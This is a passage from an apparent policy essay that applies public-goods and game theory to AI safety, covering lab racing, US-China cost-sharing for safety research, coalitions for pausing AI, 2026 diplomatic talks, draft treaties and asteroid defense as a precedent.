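This is an exception to the view that a company must race if its competitor does, but it applies mainly to a leader. Once the rival has caught up and moved above the threshold, the first firm can't remove the danger by staying behind. A leader already far above the threshold may also keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and would be dangerous in itself.

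It is hard to tell which case describes the real industry. If Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% were spread over five years, the risk would be about 2 to 6% a year, which is mostly within the racing range in this example. Both cutoffs also rise in proportion to how quickly capability increases profits. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing, and growth like that would make a race attractive at much higher levels of danger. On the other hand, a 75% risk over 18 months is equivalent to a hazard rate of more than 90% a year, far above either cutoff. The labs in Gan's model race at that level of danger partly because they can't respond to each other's restraint.

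Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because firms give up less growth by staying safe. This progress is free in the model, but in reality someone has to pay for it. A government that did so could make labs more willing to restrain themselves.

### Why hidden capabilities hurt

At middling levels of danger, firms pace only if each fears that cheating will make its rival start racing. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice cheating at once. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. A firm can race in secret during the delay and, once its rival finds out, keep the lead it has built.

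The damage from a delay depends on how close the risk is to the lower cutoff of 5% a year. With the earlier numbers and a discount rate of 15% a year, pacing survives a delay of up to about five months if the risk is 5.2% a year, one year if it is 5.5%, and eight years if it is 8%. Below 5%, no amount of openness helps, and at 10% or more, pacing survives any delay. Outside inspectors who can see a lab's internal models would therefore help most when firms are only just willing to cooperate.

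Even when pacing succeeds, it usually requires restraint from both firms. When the danger is moderate, each firm holds back only because the other does, so the two are what Olson calls an intermediate group rather than a privileged one.

### What one lab would pay for alone

A lab can pass Olson's test for a modest research program. The table shows how much of the total risk a program must remove to repay the company, based on Anthropic's market value of $1.75 trillion and leaving out the value of any lives, including the founders'.

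| Cost of program | Cut in risk needed | Share of a 25% risk | Share of a 10% risk | Share of a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.06 points | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3% |
| $10 billion | 0.6 points | 2% | 6% | 29% |
| $100 billion | 5.7 points | 23% | 57% | Impossible |

A lab whose leaders accept Amodei's range should be willing to spend $1 billion on research that removes less than 1% of the danger, even if it cares only about its share price. It might spend $10 billion if it had good projects and expected rivals to adopt the results. Revenue from safer products would also offset some of the cost. But a company should pay for the $100 billion program only if it believes both that the risk is very high and that money can remove a large part of it.

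Restraint is much harder to justify. If a month's delay reduces a lab's expected value by 2.75%, as in Gan's model, a lab that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% would have to think its own delay removed about a quarter of that risk to justify the delay. No lab has good reason to believe that a single month would reduce the risk that much.

The exception is a lab whose founders have firm control, think catastrophe is more likely than not, and care more about surviving than about winning. They would also need enough money to keep the company running after it fell behind. Anthropic's founders come closest to having that control, but Amodei's estimate of the risk is well below 50%, and the company has to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power.

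## Two willing payers: when each waits for the other

The United States and China would each gain by paying for the whole $100 billion safety program. It is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans and about $800 billion to the Chinese, at the Sichuan value of a life. But each country would be $100 billion better off if the other paid. Each therefore has a reason to wait, and if both wait, the program doesn't happen.

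Olson presumed that a privileged group would get its public good. Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, agrees as long as only one member is willing to pay alone. If two are willing, Taylor calls the group "doubly privileged" and argues that the presumption no longer holds.

### A game of chicken

Suppose one program does the whole job and a second would add nothing. The table shows each country's net gain.

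| | China pays | China waits |
|---|---|---|
| United States pays | US $3.3 trillion, China $0.7 trillion | US $3.3 trillion, China $0.8 trillion |
| United States waits | US $3.4 trillion, China $0.7 trillion | Nothing for either |

Each country does better by waiting if the other pays but, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, does better by paying if the other waits. Game theorists call this chicken, after the dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. There are two stable outcomes, one in which the United States pays and one in which China does, and it isn't obvious which will happen.

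Taylor, who developed this argument with Hugh Ward in 1982, thinks many environmental problems have the same structure. For example, two factories might share a small lake that can absorb the waste from only one of them. Each would like to keep polluting while the other stops, but would stop if it knew the other would continue, because a dead lake would cost it more than cleaning up.

In chicken, a player gains by being the first to rule out paying. If Congress banned spending on the safety program and China believed the ban would last, China's best response would be to fund the program itself. Taylor suggests that Japan and the Soviet Union used this tactic in whaling, by showing that they would keep hunting so that other nations would stop. If both sides try it at once, neither pays. Taylor still expects more cooperation than in a prisoner's dilemma, partly because cautious players may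 see this danger and pay. A government that wanted to avoid the worst outcome would always pay, since waiting could leave it with no protection.

The two sides can also avoid the problem by talking. FAO's *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property* gives the example of two fishermen who each earn 10, but only 2 if foreign trawlers move in. Lobbying the government to keep the trawlers out costs 4, which they split if both lobby. If they decide independently, nobody lobbies one time in nine, and each can expect 7.33. If they toss a coin to choose who lobbies, each can expect 8. The loser has no reason to back out, because he knows the winner won't lobby. The United States and China could divide safety research in a similar way without a way to enforce the deal.

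The game is no longer Chicken if a second program is useful enough. If a second program lowered the risk by another 0.01 percentage points, a tenth as much as the first, it would be worth $340 billion to the United States but only about $80 billion to China. The United States should then pay regardless of what China does, and China should let it, as Little Atlantis did with its larger ally. This may describe alignment research better than the table does, because several teams are more likely to succeed than one.

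### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyzes a version with any number of players, in which one volunteer is enough to provide the good for everyone.

Let c be the cost of volunteering, v the value of the good to each player, and N the number of players who would pay alone. A player who pays gets v − c for certain. A player who waits gets v, unless all the others wait too. If each player waits with probability q, waiting is worth

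v × (1 − q^(N−1)).

If the players are identical and can't coordinate, the only stable q is the one that makes paying and waiting equally good. If paying were better, everyone would pay, and each player would then prefer to wait. If waiting were better, everyone would wait, and each would then prefer to pay. Setting the two values equal gives

q = (c/v)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody pays if all N players wait, which happens with probability q^N, or

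(c/v)^(N/(N−1)).

| c/v | Two players | Five players | Very many players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 88% | 90% |

Adding players makes failure more likely, because each relies more on the others. But the chance of failure never exceeds c/v. For the United States, the research program's c/v is about 0.03. If every willing payer had the same ratio, the program would fail for lack of a volunteer at most about 3% of the time, even with a hundred payers.

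High stakes therefore make waiting less likely only when the measure does little harm compared with the risk it removes. Suppose a year's pause by either country would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. It would save 3.4 million American lives in expectation, but in Jones' example of halved mortality it would also lose 1.7 million. The ratio of lives lost to lives saved, c/v, would be 0.5, and if China's ratio were the same, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither country would pause. If the pause removed only 0.55 points of risk, c/v would be about 0.9, and the chance that neither would pause would rise to about four in five. Even these figures assume that one country's pause is enough.

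Governments don't choose policies at random, but the same reasoning implies that an official who is unsure what a rival will do should pay if the chance that nobody else will is greater than c/v. The United States should fund the research unless it is more than 97% sure that China will. China, with a c/v of 0.125, should fund it unless it is more than 87.5% sure that the United States will. A country considering the one-point pause should wait if it is even 51% sure that its rival will pause.

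### When one player has more to gain

When the players are unequal, the formula can give the strange result that the one who gains more waits more often. Each player's chance of waiting has to make the other indifferent between paying and waiting, so it depends on the other's costs and benefits. The United States gains far more from the program than China does, but it would wait 12.5% of the time and China only 3%.

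*Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) compares this to three bystanders watching someone drown. Only one can swim, yet the theory predicts that the other two are more likely to jump in. Diekmann tested the prediction on 328 students at the University of Mannheim and analyzed the answers of the 301 who understood the payoffs. In one version, the good was worth 100 points to each of two players, and providing it cost one player 10 points and the other 50. The formula predicts that the low-cost player will wait 50% of the time and the high-cost player 10%, but 5% of the low-cost players and 81% of the high-cost players waited.

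People seem to expect the player with the most to gain to act, and that player usually does. By this logic, the United States would pay for the research program. But at these rates, neither player would pay in about 4% of random pairs, close to the 5% that the formula predicts.

With equal costs of 50 points, the students waited less often than the formula predicts. In pairs, 39% of them waited, which implies that about 15% of pairs would get nothing, compared with the predicted 25%. In groups of five, 72% waited, which implies failure in about 19% of groups, compared with the predicted 42%. Larger groups still did slightly worse, as the theory predicts.

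FAO gives a reason to doubt that the richer player will always pay. A rich landowner with other income can neglect an irrigation canal, knowing that a poor neighbor will repair it to avoid starving. Neither country would have anything to fall back on after extinction, so the United States doesn't have the landowner's advantage over China. It could still announce first that it won't pay, but China might not believe it, given how much the United States would lose by keeping its word.

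### What waiting costs when the danger is growing

A country that decides not to pay today can still pay next year. Weesie's *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (1994) distinguishes cases in which players can see each other's behavior from cases in which they can't. If the two countries' safety programs were public, each would have to decide how long to wait for the other. If the programs were classified, the countries would effectively choose at the same moment, as in Diekmann's formula.

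Bliss and Nalebuff's *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (1984) studies players who each know their own cost of providing a public good but not anyone else's. Players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost provides the good. Because that player doesn't know its cost is the lowest, it also waits for a while, and everyone goes without the good in the meantime.

Suppose either of two identical countries could fund a $100 billion program alone, and each loses $10 billion for every month without one. Waiting another month costs a country $10 billion but saves it $100 billion if the other steps in, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other has at least a 10% chance of stepping in that month. Bulow uses this kind of condition to analyze wars of attrition, in which each side accepts losses to outlast the other. If each country steps in at a rate of 10% a month, the average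 wait is five months and each loses $50 billion on average. Together they lose $100 billion, as much as the program itself costs.

If the monthly loss is $50 billion instead, the average wait falls to one month. A larger loss from delay should therefore make governments act sooner, provided they notice it.

They may not notice if the danger is growing. Suppose the decisive moment for AI is five years away, and the program loses a sixtieth of its value for each month it starts late. Delay then costs Americans about $57 billion a month, so the United States shouldn't wait even two months to save $100 billion, however sure it is that China will pay. But if American officials think the decisive moment is 30 years away, they will estimate that delay costs only about $9 billion a month, and they might wait more than ten months. If it is actually five years away, that wait will cost Americans $600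 billion.

*Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) argues that a known deadline could remove the delay entirely. In the five-year example, the program stops being worth $100 billion to China when 7.5 months remain, and to the United States when less than two months remain. Between those dates, the United States knows China will never pay, so the United States pays. China can foresee this, so it won't pay just before that period either, and the United States has no reason to wait for China. The same argument applies to every earlier month back to the start, so the United States pays immediately.

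This requires both governments to know the deadline and each other's costs and benefits, and to reason backward through five years. Nobody knows when the decisive moment for AI will come, so the kind of delay Bliss and Nalebuff describe seems more likely. But both analyses suggest that the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost should go first.

Bilodeau and Slivinski also mention that some jobs come with perks, and that a professor might run for department chair just to keep a colleague out. Safety research may have perks too. If the United States wants American labs to own the best methods of controlling AI, it won't want to leave the work to China.

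### Shared ruin in the laboratory

People in experiments sometimes fail to prevent a shared disaster even when they could easily afford to. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the classic study in 2008, with 30 groups of six students. Each student received €40 and in each of ten rounds could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held €120 at the end, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, that they would all lose it.

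At a 90% risk, five of the ten groups reached the target. At 50% one group did, and at 10% none did.

A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. One who paid nothing in a failed group could expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. It therefore made sense for groups to fail at 10%, and at 50% the expected amounts were equal. At 90%, everyone would have gained by reaching the target, but half of the groups still missed it.

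*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that whether a group avoids a shared loss depends heavily on whether its members know how much protection is enough. The experiment put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a large sum, €15 in the basic version. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

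When the students knew they needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. It made no significant difference whether they knew the size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, all 20 groups failed. Average purchases fell from more than 150 chips to fewer than 80, and most students bought less than they had pledged.

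Although this looks bad for AI, where nobody knows how much safety work would be enough, the incentives in the experiment were very different from a great power's. Once a group had 100 chips, one more lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer got €0.20 for a chip that cost €1. Each student therefore failed Olson's test, whereas the United States would gain 34 times what it spent on the research program.

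A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg fits this explanation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that every group still failed when the threshold was between 140 and 160 chips, but 40% succeeded when it was between 145 and 155. Cooperation began to recover once an extra €1 chip was worth more than €1 to its buyer. It was worth about €0.80 in the wider range and €1.55 in the narrower one.

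Hurlstone and colleagues used a version of Milinski's game to test whether a warning halfway through could help. Forty groups of six played, and players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the target. When players knew the target was $120, 90% of groups raised that much, compared with 30% when it could be anything from $0 to $240. When a warning narrowed that range to $108–$132, 70% of groups raised $120, though with only ten groups per version the increase could be due to chance. Only 20% of the warned groups raised the $132, or $22 per player, that would have guaranteed their safety.

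### From students to states

No player in the Milinski and Barrett experiments could prevent the disaster alone. In Milinski's game, each student had €40 and the group needed €120. The results are therefore weak evidence about two countries that could each fund the whole research program. They are better evidence about restraint, which may fail unless several actors take part. The costs in Milinski's game also resemble those of restraint more than those of research. A fair share was half of everything a player had, while the $100 billion for research is about 0.3% of annual US GDP.

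The students were also playing for pocket money. Someone who would gamble €20 might be much more careful with their life, though a government's decision also depends on how much the danger matters in its politics. Milinski's students couldn't talk to each other at all, while governments can talk for years. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports a later experiment in which letting players share their feelings and expectations improved the results, even in culturally mixed groups, but had little effect on committed free riders.

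Politics may also change who makes the decision. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected representatives to play for them. Voters tended to favor selfish representatives, who contributed little and left the others to make up the difference. The others mostly did, so the disaster was usually avoidable. Two leaders elected or promoted for that kind of toughness might each wait for the other to give in.

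## The smallest group that gains by paying without the rest

A country that gains nothing by pausing its AI program alone might gain a lot by pausing together with its main rival, even if everyone else carried on. So a few actors may pass Olson's test together when none passes it alone. The minimum profitable coalition is the smallest group whose members each gain by contributing together, even if no one else contributes.

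In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling defined k as the size of the smallest coalition that gains by paying even if nobody else does. The coalition's members resent the free riders, who do better than they do, but they are still better off than if nobody had paid. The political scientist Russell Hardin built on the idea in *Collective Action* (1982), where Olson's privileged group is a group with a k of one.

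### Four out of ten

Suppose ten actors are developing AI. Each one that holds back pays 10 and gives every actor, including itself, a benefit of 3. If m actors hold back, each of them gets

3m − 10,

and each of the others gets 3m.

| Number holding back | Payoff to each that holds back | Payoff to each of the others | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
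| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 200 |

Three actors would lose by holding back together and four would gain, so k is four.

A coalition of four holds together for the same reason as the four households sharing a lamp. If one member leaves, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they leave too, and the first to leave gains nothing instead of 2.

If a fifth member joins, each of the five gets 5. But a member that leaves gets 12, because the other four still gain by continuing. So one leaves, and the coalition shrinks back to four.

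Each actor would rather be one of the six outsiders, who get 12 each, than one of the four coalition members. All ten may therefore wait for four others to form the coalition, just as two willing payers may each wait for the other.

### Agreements that nobody can enforce

No world government can hold countries to a treaty, so a treaty can last only if each member prefers to stay. Barrett (1994) took this as the essential feature of international environmental treaties and built two models of them in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In both models, when many countries share the resource, a treaty improves little on what they would do separately.

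The ten-actor example has the same problem. The coalition of four produces a total gain of 80, which is 40% of what all ten could achieve. With 100 actors, four are still enough to form a coalition, but they produce only 4% of the possible gain.

Raising the stakes makes the stable coalition smaller. If each actor that restrains itself gives everyone 6 instead of 3, two are enough, and a third would leave. Those two produce 20% of the gain that all ten could produce. If the benefit is only 1.1, all ten have to take part, and each gains 1. So the fear of extinction could make it easier for a few countries to act, yet give the rest no more reason to join.

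These results depend on the simple payoffs. Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that the consensus that stable coalitions are small is based on examples with particular formulas.

Schelling also described how restraint might spread beyond the first coalition. Once four of the ten have committed themselves, the other six get 12 each. If four of those six form their own coalition, its members gain too, because they each get 24 − 10, or 14. Eight actors would then be holding back, in two coalitions that each need all four members. Schelling concluded that a coalition can be too large, because if the first had recruited seven, the remaining three would be too few to form another.

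This assumes that members can see when someone leaves. Suppose the payoffs arrive monthly and the coalition of four would otherwise last a year, so a loyal member gets 2 a month, or 24 in total. A member that secretly resumes work gets 9 a month until the others find out and quit, so cheating leaves it better off if it stays hidden for more than about 2.7 months. Labs could hide new models for that long, so a coalition on AI would probably not last without inspections.

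### When one is enough and when everyone must join

Suppose one of the ten actors gets a benefit of 12 from its own restraint instead of 3, perhaps because it has more people to protect. It gains 2 by holding back alone, so k is one and the group is privileged.

Many scholars of international politics once thought that public goods such as open trade needed a dominant country of this kind, a view called hegemonic stability theory. In 1985 the political scientist Duncan Snidal used k to argue against it. A few middling powers can form a coalition that gains by paying, so cooperation can continue after the dominant country declines. Snidal's models suggested that the decline could leave the world better off. In the example, a country whose private benefit fell from 12 to 3 would stop acting alone, but it could join three others in paying, and every outsider would then get 12 instead of 3.

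Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, supported Snidal's conclusion but thought his defense of it was ill-founded, and offered a different model. All of these models show that the few middling powers would gain if they acted together, but not that they will do so.

For a weakest-link good, k is the total number of actors. Suppose restraint protects nobody unless all ten actors hold back. If they do, each gets 30 and gives up 10. If only nine hold back, each of the nine loses 10. Nobody wants to leave the full group of ten, because leaving would forfeit a net gain of 20. But a single actor who thinks racing is worth more than 20 can block the agreement. The other nine could try to buy its consent, since the agreement would give them a combined net gain of 180.

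The number of outsiders matters for some goods but not for others. It doesn't matter for a lighthouse, which is Schelling's example, and safety research is similar. A few shipowners can split the cost of a lighthouse and get the same light however many other ships use it.

Restraint is more like Schelling's example of whaling. If enough outsiders hunt without limit, careful whalers can't protect the stock or themselves, however many of them there are. In another example, a harbor clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to sail only a third of the time, 30 of their ships and the ten others use the harbor at once, which is exactly its limit. With 120 owners, all of them would have to agree to keep it from clogging. If training powerful AI becomes cheaper, more countries and companies will be able to do it, and a coalition that is large enough today may become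 too small.

### Four possible coalitions for AI

A coalition that wanted to delay dangerous AI would have to decide how long a delay it needed, because a longer delay requires more members. The table compares four possible coalitions. The second row assumes that chip controls would halve the speed at which China catches up.

| Coalition | What it could supply | Who could undo it | How long that would take |
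|---|---|---|---|
| American labs under one rule | A halt by the current leaders | Chinese labs | Six to nine months |
| The United States and the allies that supply AI chips | The same halt, with China catching up more slowly | China, with its own chips, smuggled chips and better algorithms | 12 to 18 months |
| The United States and China | A halt by both leading countries | Developers elsewhere | A couple of years, or less |
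| All states able to build frontier AI | A delay with no fixed end | Secret projects and cheaper training methods | From several years to decades |

**American labs under one rule.** A government can stop its companies from leaving the group, which nobody can do with countries. In the ten-actor example, a government that controlled five of the actors would order them all to hold back regardless of what the other five did, since each would gain 5. If it controlled only three, it would not give that order. A common rule could achieve much more than one careful lab, since one lab brings only 27% of the benefit in Gan's model.

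But Gan's model has no Chinese labs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Other recent measures of the gap are slightly longer, at seven to nine months. In Jones' example of halved mortality, a six-month delay would be worthwhile for Americans only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

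**The United States and its chip suppliers.** The United States can make a pause last longer if it also slows China down. It designs most of the leading AI chips, but Taiwan manufactures them, South Korea supplies much of their memory, and the Netherlands and Japan make essential factory equipment.

A small coalition can be enough here because making a chip requires every input. If only one country makes a vital machine, that country can delay new factories by itself. If two countries make substitutes, both have to refuse to sell. This makes denying chips to China much easier to organize than getting every developer in the world to hold back.

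But the coalition can't take away the chips China already has, and China makes some of its own. An embargo also gives China more reason to build a complete supply chain, which would weaken the next embargo. Nobody knows whether controls would halve China's speed, but if they did, an eight-month lead would last 16 months. Controls could also make China less willing to join a larger coalition.

A joint pause by the United States and China could pass Olson's test even if a pause by either country alone would fail it. Suppose a year's pause would delay medical progress and so cause as many expected deaths in each country as a half-point increase in extinction risk. If one country pauses alone, the risk falls by 0.2 percentage points, because the other soon builds a similar system, but if both pause, it falls by 2 points.

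Each country would be worse off by the equivalent of 0.3 points of extinction risk if it paused alone, but better off by 1.5 points if both paused. For the United States, that gain is worth about 5.1 million lives. So k is two, and neither country would gain by leaving unless racing alone was worth more to it than 1.3 points. If China resumed work while the United States kept pausing, for example, China would save the lives it was losing to the pause but get only the 0.2-point reduction in risk.

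The 2-point reduction is the weak point, because it depends on the pause producing a lot of useful safety work and on other countries not catching up during that year. The MIRI researchers think a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer reached the frontier. By Epoch AI's count, countries other than the United States and China received about 18% of the AI computing power added since 2022.

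That estimate dates from November 2025 and may already be too long, because open-weight models now follow the best closed ones closely. A developer in a third country could start from an open-weight model instead of repeating the work. The developer would still need a great many chips to improve the model much further, and the two governments could make those chips hard to buy.

**All states able to build frontier AI** could in principle act together to delay superintelligence until researchers knew how to control it. They would have to watch for projects small or well hidden enough to escape inspectors, and such projects would become more dangerous every year as algorithms improved. Suppose a dangerous system now needs 100 times as much computing power as a treaty allows, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. The system would fit under the limit in a little over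 four years. If the treaty also restricted research and halved the rate of progress, the limit would work for more than eight years.

The smallest useful coalition depends on how long the pause lasts. The United States might gain from pausing its own labs for six months. It would probably need China for a pause of a year or two, and nearly everyone else for anything longer.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

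The United States and China talked about AI three times in 2026 without agreeing to limit it. Their leaders discussed guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

The clearest result came in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. China's list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026),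 because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

An incident channel needs both countries, since a warning is useless if nobody receives it. Each gives up very little to set one up, which may explain why they could agree on it. Both would give up much more by limiting AI development, and they were further apart on that. At the same summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

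On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was a plan for the talks, and China had not promised to follow it. A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

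Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on the security risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence", along with energy and farm products, as an area for cooperation. The account mentions no new agreement on AI.

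The next day, Bessent announced one, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The rule could prevent some disasters if both armies follow it, but each may worry that waiting for human approval will make it slower than an opponent that cheats. The rule also wouldn't slow the development of more capable AI.

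The United States is pursuing both the chip coalition and the coalition with China. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open in Shenzhen. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American chip restrictions would test the improved relations. The two policies don't have to conflict, since a government might offer to relax chip controls in return for inspections. But if China expects the controls to continue whatever it does, they give it no reason to hold back.

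### Britain's proposal for the G20

Britain wants a larger group to act. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

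So far no other country has accepted this British aim. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Checks by independent experts who rely on these methods have the same limitations.

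The G20 has more members than a joint pause by the United States and China would need, and it leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. If every member except those two signed the compact, the labs closest to superintelligence could carry on as before. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs both countries to join.

Britain will also seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes sense for limits on AI, since British limits would barely affect American and Chinese labs. There is less reason to wait on incident reporting and outside testing, which could protect people in Britain even if no other country required them.

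### Treaties for everyone

The most ambitious proposals try to cover every country. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft, is open to all states. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI extinction risk. It is meant as an illustration, written by people who say they are not policymakers.

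MIRI's researchers assume something close to a weakest-link good. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Yet under their draft treaty, the United States and China would start a coalition without waiting for everyone to agree, run its executive council and then bring in other countries.

The main limits apply to training, which the draft measures in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs:

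- It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- It also restricts research that would lead toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

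The coalition would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and threaten them with sanctions. In the ten-actor example, an outsider that joins pays 10 and gets back 3 from its own restraint, so any reward or penalty worth more than 7 would make joining worthwhile. The original four could afford the rewards, since paying the other six slightly more than 7 each would cost about 42, and the four would gain a total of 72 from the six joining.

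Payments and sanctions may not work on a government that thinks superintelligence would make it supreme. Under the draft, the coalition would disrupt that government's project as a last resort, which brings back the dangers of sabotage and escalation. The MIRI researchers also accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and delay useful AI. They think these losses are smaller than the danger of a race. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and propose building up to one in stages.

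## Cases in which one great power paid for global protection

The United States does most of the world's searching for dangerous asteroids, though no treaty requires it to. Great powers have also helped to protect the ozone layer, eradicate smallpox and dismantle a former enemy's nuclear weapons. Olson's test can be roughly applied to each case by comparing the payer's own gain with its costs and with anything it gave up to a rival. It also matters whether the payer acted alone, because the best-known successes involved more helpers than people tend to remember.

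### Asteroids

NASA, the American space agency, funds the surveys that have found well over 90% of the known near-Earth asteroids. More than 38,000 were known by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The program that runs the search had a budget of only $41 million that year, and its catalog serves every country.

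Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, since only one spacecraft has to succeed. In September 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. The mission cost roughly $325 million and shortened Dimorphos's orbit of almost 12 hours by about 33 minutes.

NASA's next big project is NEO Surveyor, a $1.6 billion infrared space telescope that should find dark asteroids and ones that approach from the direction of the Sun. Its cost is hard to justify by American self-interest alone. An asteroid at least 140 meters wide hits the Earth about once every 20,000 years. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so its chance of a direct hit in the next century is about 1 in 10,000. The inspector general describes one asteroid of roughly this size that could have leveled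 buildings more than 20 kilometers away. A circle of that radius holds about 44,000 Americans on average, so the expected loss over the century is four or five lives, or about $44 million at $10 million per life.

The case is stronger for larger asteroids. An asteroid at least a kilometer wide hits Earth about once every 700,000 years, and astronomers have already found about 95% of them. The chance that an undiscovered one hits this century is therefore about 1 in 140,000. If the resulting crop failures killed a tenth of Americans, the expected loss would be about $2.4 billion. So most of the telescope's value to Americans comes from the few asteroids that would threaten everyone, as the argument about shared extinction implies. But discounting at 2% a year reduces the $2.4 billion to about $1 billion, which is less than the telescope costs.

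The United States therefore seems to be paying for more than its own safety. The telescope will also produce useful science, and the asteroid search is popular. In a Pew survey that the inspector general cites, six in ten Americans called asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA.

Even so, the government has paid late and too little. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 meters wide by 2020. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45%. NEO Surveyor needed $174 million in 2023, but the White House requested only $39.9 million, according to Alliance for Space Development's *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*. Congress raised this to $90 million, which a NASA official told SpaceNews wasn't enough to restore the planned 2026 launch. The inspector general blames funding constraints for delaying the launch to 2028 and raising the total cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The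 delay probably cost the government far more than the $84 million it saved in 2023.

The project has since made up some lost time. *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reports that NASA told a House hearing it expected to launch the telescope several months before the official deadline of June 2028. NASA (2026) announced in October that the telescope's sunshade, its largest component, was ready. Yet the inspector general found that only one full-time civil servant oversaw the whole planetary defense office in May 2025, the same number as in 2014.

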